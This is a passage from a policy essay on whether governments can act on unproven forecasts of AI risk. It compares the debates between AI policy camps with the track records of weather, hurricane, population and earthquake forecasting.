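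The historical part of Casper and colleagues' case is weaker. They recall a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. But the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Disputing deaths that doctors had counted, as the tobacco industry did, is different from asking for evidence of a harm nobody has yet seen. Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the warnings proved right, but officials need to see the false alarms too to judge how much an early warning is worth.

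A closer parallel comes from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Scientists predicted damage from global warming and damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected either, and the predictions prompted people to look. An unproven forecast can be useful in this way because acting on it only requires taking a measurement.

The argument that waiting is harmful applies to fears of biased software or mass unemployment as much as to extinction, so it does not favour any one forecast. How much harm waiting does also depends on a forecast. If a dangerous capability is ten years away, a government can spend two years gathering evidence at little risk, but if it is one year away, the same delay may make regulation too late to prevent any of the harm. Somebody who doubts the short timelines will therefore doubt that waiting is so harmful.

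Casper and colleagues try to avoid this problem by choosing measures that they describe as "fully risk-agnostic". That is nearly true, but requiring developers to register any system above some threshold of cost or computing power relies on a modest forecast that the largest systems are the ones to watch. They concede that both thresholds can be poor proxies for risk, but answer that a mistake would only give some companies unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for registration. Their defense of outside risk assessments is less convincing. They point out that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome of these measures, but a promise is less of a burden than a legal duty because a company can drop it.

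### The evidence-based programme

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, 17 researchers, including Narayanan, wrote that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of risk that meets a high standard (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). Casper and colleagues objected that the statement's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to know when the field had reached them, and that existing work arguably met some of them already. Conditions this vague make it easy to put off action.

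The 2024 statement nevertheless called for an early-warning system and a blueprint that matches possible developments with policy responses prepared in advance. It argued that people could agree on such a blueprint without agreeing on how likely the developments were.

A larger group of 20, again including Narayanan, published a fuller set of proposals in *Science* in July 2025. The article's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, said in a Stanford HAI interview about it, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments are not "paralyzed" by the lack of it. He acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. The group wanted companies to be more open about how they reduce risks. It also wanted outside testing before release, with the results and conditions made public, and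 legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

Both camps want governments to act now to get information, and both accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay heavier restrictions. They disagree more about compulsion and thresholds. Casper and colleagues would immediately require registration above a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a registry might help, but that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in American and European rules, and they wanted more rigorous studies first. For a rule that mainly produces paperwork, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument, since a register would supply some of the data for those studies.

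The evidence-based programme also leaves room for forecasts. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that health policy may rely on the observed results of randomised trials, while economic policy may treat macroeconomic forecasts as evidence. Somebody would still have to decide which forecasts of AI are credible. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for forming a scientific consensus on such matters and proposed that the largest AI research conference create one. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors use standard phrases tied to stated ranges of probability when they cannot agree, which is close to what Hickman wanted in place of "negligible".

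### Where the positions part

The AI 2027 team and their critics agree on much of this too. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they jointly endorsed transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, whichever timeline proves right. They still disagree, because of four underlying disputes, about what a government should do when the evidence is thin and the measure would restrict people.

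Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters who lack a reference class or an accepted theory to earn trust through a record. Historical evidence can show whether weather, population and climate forecasters earned trust that way. If governments relied on some of them before anyone had checked their results, requiring a record from AI forecasters looks unusually strict, unless the older fields had other grounds for trust, such as tested physics.

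People disagree about what the record of AI forecasting shows. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI Snake Oil* that there was no past data for calibrating predictions of the risk from AI. The AI Futures Project thinks that extrapolating trends has probably worked better than intuition alone, and finds a "surprisingly good track record" in forecasts based on the computing power of the brain. Its own examples include the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

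Accuracy about the next few years may not carry over to larger and more distant events. At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none, though they still disagreed "wildly" about the long term. If both sides give the same probabilities to all events through 2028, their scores that year will be identical, and an official won't be able to use them to decide which side to believe about 2040.

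The last dispute is over how accurate a forecast must be before a government acts on it. Casper and colleagues have in mind measures that impose little burden, while Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking mostly of restrictions, so both can be right about their own examples. A forecast accurate enough to justify a registration form may be far too weak to justify banning open models.

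## Weather forecasting: trust built by daily scoring

People who ask AI forecasters for a track record often have weather forecasting in mind. Meteorologists learn within days whether they were right, and many publish their scores. But governments began relying on weather forecasts before anyone had shown that the forecasts had skill, and the first British warning service survived more because of support from sailors and ports than because of its results.

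### FitzRoy's storm warnings

Admiral Robert FitzRoy ran the Meteorological Department of the Board of Trade, the British ministry responsible for merchant shipping. In September 1860 he began collecting weather reports by telegraph, and in February 1861 he began warning ports of coming gales, which they announced by hoisting a signal. That August he started sending daily forecasts to newspapers. He worked from rules of thumb, since nobody yet understood how storms develop. His warnings had no track record when they began, but they called for only the weakest form of deference, since a captain who saw the signal was free to sail anyway.

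After FitzRoy's death in 1865, a committee led by the statistician Francis Galton reviewed his work. Hansard's *Storm warnings resolution* records an MP reading out the committee's figures in an 1867 debate. FitzRoy's department had issued 414 warnings in three years, and storms followed 75% of them. It got the wind direction right in only 38%. The signals distinguished just two halves of the compass, so random guessing would have done about as well or better.

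The 75% is hard to interpret. The committee counted a warning as correct if a gale followed within two or three days, and nobody worked out how often a gale would have followed a warning issued at random. On British coasts in winter, that may have been often. The figures also left out gales that came without a warning. We therefore don't know whether FitzRoy's warnings had skill in the sense Gilbert later gave the word in the argument over Finley's tornado forecasts.

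In other tables, the committee scored each observing station separately. If FitzRoy warned a stretch of coast with nine stations and only one recorded a gale, the committee counted one success and eight failures. By that rule, 236 of the 387 warnings in December 1863 were correct, or 61%. Counting each sea area once, as forecasters do today, gives 68 out of 76, or 89%.

The committee objected that the forecasts followed no precise rules and rested on too few facts. It recommended ending the daily forecasts but continuing the storm warnings while testing the principles behind them. The Met Office's *Robert FitzRoy*, a page about the service's founder, wrongly states that the committee wanted all forecasting to stop. The last daily forecast appeared in May 1866. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, then took charge of the work and refused to predict storms, so the warnings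 stopped that December.

Thomas Milner Gibson, the minister who had ordered the review, defended the decision in the Commons. He said FitzRoy had made many successful prophecies, but nobody had established that he used a system other people could apply. That is a fair objection to relying on a dead man's record, but it is weaker because FitzRoy had not done all the forecasting himself. His deputy had done most of it since late 1864, and storms followed 75% of the warnings in 1864–65, the same as the three-year average.

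Ports and scientific societies protested the suspension, and the Commons received 28 petitions. Joseph Baxendell, a scientist in Manchester, argued that a science of prediction advances best by continually comparing its predictions with what happens. The suspension made such comparisons impossible. According to Hansard, the new committee still declined to issue warnings in June 1867, saying it was collecting information from which it would sooner or later be able to frame rules.

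It gave way only after the government threatened to withdraw its grant. From the end of 1867 it telegraphed news of storms already in progress and left sailors to work out where the storms were heading. It restored proper warnings in 1874 and public forecasts in 1879. In 1887 the head of the office wrote that its forecasting principles were still mainly FitzRoy's, so the long pause had not produced a better method.

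The government therefore relied on forecasts before they had been proven accurate. But it was only offering information that captains could ignore, so the case is a poor precedent for restricting people based on an untested forecast.

### Computers and the scores they had to beat

Forecasters relied on maps and experience until the mid-twentieth century. In April 1950 the meteorologists Jule Charney and Ragnar Fjørtoft and the mathematician John von Neumann used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to forecast the weather from physical equations. This method, called numerical prediction, divides the atmosphere into a grid and starts from the observed conditions at each point. The computer calculates how they will change over a short interval, then repeats the calculation from the new conditions. ENIAC took about a day to forecast one day ahead. Sweden began routine numerical forecasts in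 1954, and the United States followed in 1955.

These forecasts rested on tested physics, which FitzRoy's had lacked, but meteorologists scored them anyway. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, recalls working at a US Air Force weather centre in Alaska as the first computer charts came out. The staff there used a measure similar to the S1 score, which Teweles and Wobus had published in 1954. It compares pressure differences between neighbouring points, because these drive the wind:

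S1 = 100 × Σ |forecast difference − observed difference| / Σ (larger of the two differences)

A perfect forecast scores zero. If a forecast predicts a pressure difference of 6 units and observers measure 4, it scores 100 × 2/6 = 33. A forecast map with no pressure differences scores 100. The formula works equally well for computer-made and hand-drawn charts, so weather services could compare the two directly. The first American computer forecasts were no better than the hand-drawn ones, and forecasters needed several years to make them dependable.

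Better methods also provided baselines that were harder to beat. Glahn recommends comparing forecasters with Model Output Statistics, an automatic statistical correction of the computer's forecast. A forecaster who is more accurate than the climate average but less accurate than this correction has some skill, but adds nothing to what users can already get from a machine.

The forecasters whose predictions Brier scored in 1950 were badly overconfident. The US Weather Bureau began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and by the 1970s American forecasters were close to calibrated. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, because a forecaster who issues one rain probability a day gets 365 results a year.

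Glahn argues that forecasters should correct their own calibration rather than leave it to users. A user's correction works only while the forecaster keeps making the same mistake. If a farmer learns that "80%" from the local office really means 50%, and the office then fixes the fault and announces 50%, the farmer may still correct for the old bias and read it as 30%.

Even in this field, officials have sometimes relied on forecasts before published scores showed how good they were. American emergency managers use the Storm Prediction Center's outlooks to prepare for tornadoes, hail and damaging winds. In 2018, *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks* (Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher) noted that people treated these outlooks as a "gold standard" although much about their quality remained unknown. The paper scored 2,922 daily outlooks from 2009 to 2016. Of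 the three hazards, the forecasters did worst on tornadoes, whose probabilities they set too low. They did best on severe winds, but had roughly no skill at forecasting the most violent ones. Reliance on the outlooks was mostly justified, but earlier published scores had not shown where it wasn't.

Malmber (2008), in *Forecast Verification*, describes how the climate scientist Holly Hartmann found people reluctant to act on seasonal climate outlooks without knowing how earlier ones had done. She started a website where they could look up the results for their own region, season and lead time. These local results are more useful to a water manager than a national average, because an outlook can be skilful in one place and worthless in another.

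### What the scores show today

Meteorologists commonly estimate that global forecasts improve by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now roughly as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Hurricane forecasters have done better. Errors in the forecast position of Atlantic storms one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which covers the US National Hurricane Center's results for 2025.

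In 2025, the center's average error was 53 nautical miles two days ahead and 162 miles five days ahead. If the two-day error is a quarter of the old figure, the old one was a little over 200 miles, so the five-day forecasts in 2025 were more accurate than the old two-day forecasts. On that rough calculation, forecasters have gained about three days of lead time.

The center measures skill against CLIPER5, a simple model that predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the paths of past storms, without using the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the official Atlantic track forecasts had errors 52% smaller than CLIPER5's at 12 hours and 72% smaller at 48 hours. Their average error was smaller at 12 hours than at 48, but their skill was lower because CLIPER5 is hard to beat over such a short period, when a storm seldom has time to change course.

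A baseline also helps to separate a bad year for forecasters from a year of difficult storms. In one year, official forecasts of Atlantic hurricane strength 60 or more hours ahead had errors 40–50% above the five-year average. But the errors of the simple model used as a baseline rose by up to 90%, largely because many storms strengthened unusually fast, and the official forecasts' skill relative to that model stayed near its record high.

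Calibration is still uneven. In 2025 the center issued 664 estimates of the chance that a patch of disturbed weather in the Atlantic would become a tropical cyclone. Its two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low in the 70–90% range. When its seven-day forecasts gave a 10–30% chance, storms formed more often than that.

### How fast machine-learned models earned trust

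Weather services have recently had to decide how far to trust a new kind of model, which uses machine learning instead of solving physical equations. Developers train it on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. It forecasts further ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put such a model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation on 25 February 2025, after testing it for about 18 months. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. An ensemble version followed in July, producing 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF still runs its physics-based model alongside both, so users can compare them every day.

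The new models also depend on the old ones. According to Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *ECMWF Newsletter #183*, the vast majority are trained on ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and take their starting conditions from its physics-based system. Their developers could therefore test them on years of consistent data before issuing any forecasts.

The most successful new hurricane model comes from Google DeepMind, whose engineers worked on it with scientists at the National Hurricane Center and Colorado State University (Michigan Public, 2025). The center first used AI models in real time in 2025. According to the National Weather Service, it tested them before letting them influence decisions, and forecasters began using them as guidance as they gained experience during the season. Cangialosi and colleagues give the full results for 2025, and Local 10's *The AI hurricane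 model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September 2026.

| Season | DeepMind's track forecasts compared with official ones | Strength forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | Similar at most lead times; official better at 12 and 96 hours |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | Better from 48 to 120 hours | DeepMind the best individual model up to 48 hours, but not beyond |
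| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | Better by up to 30% at five days | About the same |

The 2025 results don't show a consistent advantage at long range, since DeepMind's model led at short lead times in the Atlantic and at long ones in the Pacific. It was also not yet available for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones. Two seasons with good results in both oceans are much more convincing, particularly as the center had published its own forecasts in advance and scored everyone on the same cases.

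In October 2025, the main American physics-based model's five-day forecasts of Hurricane Melissa's position were off by more than 500 miles on average, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. DeepMind's model performed best on that storm, although NOAA, the center's parent agency, rated the official forecast as nearly or equally good.

A year later, Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the European and American physics-based ensembles had placed the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. These figures are preliminary. Isaias was also the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026 (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). The eastern Pacific had ten, so most of that year's evidence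 about hurricanes comes from there.

### Failures on extremes

The new models have done worst at predicting the strength of storms, which matters most for extreme storms. Lang and Magnusson write in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first generation tended to produce overly smooth maps without the small-scale features of real weather. A model that smooths out the centre of a hurricane can predict its path well but badly underestimate its winds.

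ECMWF's AI model produced promising track forecasts in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than simply assuming typical behaviour for a storm. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when its developers applied it to the 2025 season. That test was a hindcast on a season whose results they already knew. The correction does not yet cover the ensemble, which professional forecasters find more useful, and Local 10's hurricane specialist advised caution about the ensemble's strength forecasts for the rest of the 2026 season.

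Human forecasters still have an advantage over models when storms strengthen very fast. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasters caught more cases of rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day, than the models available to them in real time. DeepMind's model existed for only the last of those seasons, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether it will overtake the forecasters.

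Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast shifts between runs, which matters for evacuations. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecast had the lowest average error but jumped back and forth from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the 2026 scores and thought the official forecasters had settled on the right track sooner and more steadily. Official forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency, because a county that orders an evacuation cannot easily reverse it six hours later.

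That may partly explain the 30% gap at five days. The official forecasters could consult DeepMind's model before issuing their own forecasts, so they evidently did not follow it completely. With hindsight they could have deferred to it more on tracks, but their caution towards a model in its second season seems reasonable. Like ECMWF, they gave the new models an early role without letting them replace everything else.

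### What forecasts of AI lack

DeepMind's model went from its first hurricane season to the top of the track rankings in little more than a year. New hurricane models usually take years of refinement (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The model could earn trust this quickly because its field already had plentiful outcomes, agreed measurements, public scores and stable physics, so not every promising forecasting method can do the same.

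The National Hurricane Center issued 538 official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, each predicting positions at up to eight lead times, for a total of up to 4,304 predicted positions. Many concern the same storm, so far fewer of the results are independent, but rain forecasts for hundreds of towns add thousands more outcomes every year. People who forecast AI progress can check predictions of benchmark scores fairly often. But the events that worry governments most are rare or have never happened, and a question such as when AI will fully automate programming gives forecasters only one result to score.

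Hurricane forecasters also agree on what to measure. After each season the center reconstructs every storm's path and compares all forecasts with that reconstruction. Reconstructing a path requires judgment, and even the position reported at the time can differ from the final one by several miles, but this uncertainty is small compared with the forecast errors. AI forecasters have no such agreement on terms like "human-level AI". The same forecast could be early, late or right depending on the definition, much as FitzRoy's success rate depended on whether the scorer counted stations or sea areas.

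Public scoring is the easiest of these conditions for AI forecasters to meet. Forecasting platforms already publish scores, and nothing about AI prevents companies or research groups from doing the same. The National Hurricane Center sets a demanding example by reporting its own misses. It reported that its two-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025 missed both official targets, narrowly for position (an error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52) and clearly for strength (13.7 knots against 10). An AI company's statement that it "expects" a breakthrough can't be scored this way unless it includes a target that others can check.

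AI forecasters can't rely on anything as stable as the physics of weather. Hurricanes follow the same physical laws as they did in 1931, so the Atlantic version of CLIPER5 still draws on storms from as far back as that year, and machine-learned models can also learn from old weather. AI progress, by contrast, depends on what companies invent, how much they spend and what governments allow, all of which can change within a few years. Forecasts may even change them, since a government alarmed by a prediction of rapid progress might slow that progress down. A forecaster who was right about AI from 2020 to 2025 may therefore have learned how progress worked in those years but not how it will work in the next five.

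## Population projections: used first and audited later

Population forecasters wait much longer than weather forecasters to learn whether they were right. The United Nations published its first world projections in 1951, but *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (Keilman, 1998) cites no audit of them from before 1979. Governments were using population projections to plan schools and pensions long before then. They had some reason to, because most people who will be adults over the next twenty years are already alive.

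### Ageing a population forward

Demographers project populations mainly with the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The forecaster starts with a count of the population by age and sex, moves each group up one step in age, subtracts the expected deaths and adds the expected net migrants. To get the new youngest group, the forecaster multiplies the number of women of childbearing age by an assumed birth rate. The forecaster then repeats the calculation from the new population.

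The UN long used five-year steps, but a single twenty-year step shows the logic with less arithmetic. Here is an imaginary country:

| Age in 2025 | People | Share surviving to 2045 | Net migrants | People in 2045 | Age in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 1,000,000 | 99% | 20,000 | 1,010,000 | 20–39 |
| 20–39 | 1,000,000 | 97% | 0 | 970,000 | 40–59 |
| 40–59 | 900,000 | 80% | 0 | 720,000 | 60–79 |
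| 60–79 | 600,000 | 30% | 0 | 180,000 | 80 and over |

That makes 2,880,000 adults in 2045. The number of children is harder to project because none of them has been born yet. The country has about 500,000 women aged 20–39 at any time. If they average 1.8 children each between those ages, they have 45,000 babies a year, or 900,000 by 2045. Ignoring deaths in childhood, the projected total is 3,780,000.

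If women have only 1.4 children each, there will be 700,000 children. The projection will then be 29% too high for children but less than 6% too high for the total population, and still exactly right for adults. The projected number of very old people is also sensitive to the assumed survival rate. If 40% of the oldest group survive instead of 30%, the country will have 240,000 people over 80, a third more than projected.

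If a projection gets the number of births wrong, the error compounds only once that generation is old enough to have children. In *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000), the US National Research Council therefore treats the first 25 years or so as easier to forecast than later periods.

### A good total and worse parts

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000. Forty years later it expected the figure to be 6.06 billion, which made the 1958 projection 3.6% too high, according to the National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000). The demographer Rodolfo Bulatao reports in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* that the council examined 11 world projections made since 1957. They missed the population of 2000 by 2.6% on average, and only one missed by more than 4%. But all 11 projected the same number,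 so they are closer to a single test than to 11 separate ones. The UN's projections were all too high, largely because fertility in several countries fell unexpectedly fast in the 1990s.

Projections for individual countries did much worse. The council's *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000) covers nine sets of them, from the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau. These are the average errors, ignoring direction:

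| Years ahead | Projections as published | With the starting population corrected | Baseline: constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% |

The baseline assumes that each country keeps growing at the rate of the previous five years. It uses later, better estimates of population and growth than the forecasters had, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The demographers barely beat the baseline at five years ahead, but at twenty years their error was 28% smaller. The method therefore shows skill mainly at long range, even though its errors are larger there.

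World projections are more accurate than country projections partly because country errors cancel. If a forecaster puts one country 10% too high and another of the same size 10% too low, their combined total is right. Errors in migration should cancel completely, because every emigrant from one country is an immigrant to another. That helps the world total a great deal, since forecasters got even the direction of a country's net migration wrong in 38% of cases.

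Errors also cancel within countries. Bulatao found that forecasters who projected too many births often projected too many deaths as well, perhaps because economic development lowers both. The typical country projection was 13% off when he counted the errors in each component separately, but 7% off when he let opposite errors offset each other. A country's projected total can therefore be nearly right even when the forecaster has misjudged the need for both maternity wards and nursing homes.

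### Errors by age, region and date

Keilman examined 12 sets of UN projections made between 1951 and 1988. He subtracted the error that each cohort inherited from the starting population and attributed the rest to wrong assumptions. For example, a projection that starts with 5% too many people aged 35–39 will have about 5% too many aged 40–44 five years later, even if its assumptions about deaths and migration are right.

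In Africa, almost all the error by age disappeared after this correction, so bad starting data had caused most of it. In Asia, the correction more than halved the errors for people over 40. It changed little in Europe and North America, where the data were good. Forecasters there had expected too many children, because they did not foresee the sharp fall in birth rates from the mid-1960s, and too few old people, because they underestimated improvements in survival. In the Soviet Union, forecasters expected too many old people, because life expectancy stagnated and, for men, fell.

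The National Research Council reports that, for Europe and North America, UN projections fifteen years ahead had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over. For people of roughly working age, errors in the major world regions stayed within 2%, so a labour ministry could rely on the projections much more safely than a school board could.

Keilman concluded that UN projections became clearly more accurate over time. Those published in 1958 overestimated the world's annual death rate by 0.7 percentage points on average, while those from the mid-1960s on were off by less than 0.1. But he compared all the projections with data up to 1990, so the newer ones had had less time to go wrong, which explains part of the apparent improvement. When the National Research Council compared projections of equal length, it found only weak signs of improvement after 1970.

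Bad starting data matter most in short-range projections. The council estimates that errors in the starting population explain at least 60% of the bias in five-year projections but only about 10% in thirty-year ones. Bulatao also counted errors in the starting rates of births, deaths and migration. With these included, errors in the starting data made up more than half of all error in projections as long as 25 years. In the extreme case, Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people when officials had expected 123 million.

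Even the population estimates used to score projections change. Between 1951 and 1996, UN yearbooks revised the estimate of the world's 1950 population 17 times. The National Research Council rated a 1968 projection for 2000 as 7% too high, but Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found no world projection since 1968 more than 5% off. It used newer estimates, which probably explains the difference.

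### India and East Asia

India's projections have also been more accurate for the whole country than for some states. According to Data For India's *Population projections and their track record*, the Indian government's projections made five or six years before a census were within 1–2% of the national count at the last three censuses. But its 2006 projections for 2011 were 6.5% too low for Tamil Nadu and 6.1% too low for Bihar, and it has substantially overestimated Kerala's population since the 1980s. These errors matter because policymakers use the projections to divide money between regions. India then did not hold its 2021 census, and in November 2024 officials were still using projections meant only to cover 2011 to 2021.

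The assumptions behind the projections worked poorly for fertility in East Asia. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, fitted the UN's current fertility model and two of their own to data up to 2006, then compared the forecasts with actual fertility over the next 15 years. In Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, where women were having fewer than 1.2 children on average, all three models predicted a rise. Fertility instead fell in all four, to below one child per woman in South Korea.

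The UN model assumes that very low fertility eventually recovers. Its designers first estimated the recovery from 21 countries where fertility had already risen, 19 of them in Europe. Because this sample left out countries where fertility had not recovered, it was a poor basis for estimating how likely recovery is. But the other two models have no built-in recovery and produced the same forecasting error, so the shortage of earlier cases probably mattered as well.

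### From variants to probabilities

The UN long expressed uncertainty through high and low variants. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) explains that these assume half a child more or fewer per woman than the medium projection. Nobody attached a probability to them. Each variant is conditional on its assumed birth rate, but most users took the medium one as a forecast.

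The National Research Council checked how often the outcome fell between the high and low variants in nine rounds of UN projections. For the world, it did 70% of the time. For large regions, it did less than 20% of the time five years ahead and 40% of the time 20 or more years ahead. The variants were too narrow in the short term because they differed only in their fertility assumptions. In the imaginary country above, an extra half a child per woman adds about 62,500 people in five years, or less than 2% of the population, while the average error in a real country's starting population was about 3%.

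Variants can also understate the uncertainty that matters most for pensions. In 1992 the US Census Bureau combined high fertility with low mortality and high immigration in its highest projection, and did the reverse in its lowest. For 2050, the number of working-age people varied by 26% either side of the middle projection, and the number of elderly people by 27%. Because the two rose and fell together, the ratio between them varied by only 3%, which a pension planner could easily have mistaken for near certainty.

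Probabilistic projections avoid this problem by running the cohort-component calculation thousands of times, with birth, death and migration rates drawn at random from plausible ranges. The middle 80% of results form an 80% range for any quantity, including the ratio of pensioners to workers. Statistics Netherlands pioneered official projections of this kind in the late 1990s, and the UN followed with projections for all countries in 2014.

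Few of these ranges are old enough to score. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, Keilman (2020) tested forecasts for three countries against later outcomes and knew of no earlier test on genuine forecasts.

- Norway's population ended up above the 80% ranges of both forecasts he tested, mainly because far more workers arrived from eastern Europe after the European Union expanded than forecasters had expected.
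- The Dutch population fell outside the ranges for several years, then came back inside them.
- The French forecast did badly because its starting population was off by almost 500,000. Once Keilman corrected that, it did about as well as the Dutch ones.

Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, checked a Norwegian forecast against outcomes up to 2023 and again found migration harder to predict than births or deaths. Three rich countries are too few to show whether the ranges in probabilistic forecasts are well calibrated.

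Hindcasts supply more cases. In *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018), the UN's fertility method produced 80% ranges that contained 74% of outcomes and 95% ranges that contained 87%. A revised method that allowed for errors in past data raised these figures to almost exactly 80% and 95%. But Keilman warns that neighbouring countries often share the same surprises, so a hindcast covering many countries contains fewer independent results than it seems to.

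Good overall coverage can also hide errors in particular groups. In the hindcasts by Ciganda and colleagues, the UN model's ranges contained about the right share of outcomes overall. But among populations that started with 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman, 19.6% of outcomes fell below the 80% range, when only 10% should have. A government relying on the model for such a population would have underestimated the risk of decline.

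The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. That increase doesn't prove the earlier figure was badly calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance, about 30 will happen. About 80% of the events whose probability later rises to 80% must also happen, so up to 37 of the 100 could reach that probability.

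### Why planners could rely on them

Planners had little choice but to use projections before anyone had audited them. Whoever decides how many schools to build must assume some number of pupils, and for some developing countries the UN's projections are still the only ones available. Relying on projections of adults was also reasonable, because forecasters only had to count living people and estimate how many would die or move. Later audits supported this. Projections of future children had a much weaker basis, but the same reports made them look equally reliable.

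Some AI forecasts, like population projections, combine parts that are easier and harder to predict. Data centres already under construction give a fair idea of how much computing power companies will have in two years, much as today's teenagers give a fair idea of the number of young adults in 2035. What AI systems will be able to do with that power is less certain, like the birth rate. A forecast could also be right about average AI progress but too low for cyberattacks and too high for medical research. In that case, it would be little help to a government preparing for cyberattacks.

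## Earthquake forecasting: failed predictions and tests set in advance

Demographers can already count most of the adults of 2045, but seismologists have no comparable way to foresee an earthquake. They cannot measure the stress on a fault ten kilometres underground or tell how much more it will bear. In the 1970s, many expected to be able to predict large earthquakes before long, mainly because of one success in China. After decades of disappointment, seismologists set up unusually strict tests of their own forecasts.

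### Haicheng, Parkfield and L'Aquila

On 4 February 1975 an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 struck the area around Haicheng, in north-eastern China. Officials had moved many people out of their homes hours earlier. About 2,000 of the region's more than one million inhabitants died, and the evacuation probably saved thousands. China announced that its scientists had predicted the earthquake.

The most important warning had been a burst of several hundred small earthquakes over the preceding days. Few large earthquakes have such an obvious warning sign, and most bursts of small earthquakes die away without a large one. Researchers who later reviewed the Chinese records found that local officials had made many of the decisions, so some communities evacuated their buildings and others did not. Less than 18 months later, an even larger earthquake destroyed the city of Tangshan, about 400 km away,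 and killed about 242,000 people by the official count. It had no comparable foreshocks, and nobody issued an official warning.

American seismologists made a more formal prediction at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap was 21.8 years, which put the next one in about 1988. In 1985 the US Geological Survey (USGS) endorsed a prediction, with roughly 95% confidence, that it would come by 1993.

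That confidence was hard to justify from six earthquakes. The gaps between them ranged from 12 to 32 years, with a standard deviation of 7 years, so a window of five years either side of 1988 was too narrow. The forecasters arrived at that window by treating the 1934 earthquake as an exception that had come about ten years early. In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Parkfield set off the highest level of alert, which meant at least a 37% chance of the main earthquake within three days, but it did not come. It came on 28 September 2004, and the dense network of instruments around the fault recorded no clear warning signs beforehand. The forecasters had been right about the place and the size. They had also published a window that could clearly be proved wrong, which made Parkfield a much better test than Haicheng.

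Small earthquakes had shaken L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when a government commission of experts met there on 31 March 2009. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger, because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. This reassurance was wrong, since such a swarm slightly raises the chance of a large earthquake. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

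In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge found that they had assessed the risk superficially and given false reassurance. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although many news reports said the court had punished them for failing to do so. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The courts never ruled that scientists have a duty to predict earthquakes, and the acquittals do not mean that the commission had informed the public well.

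### Predicting one event or forecasting a rate

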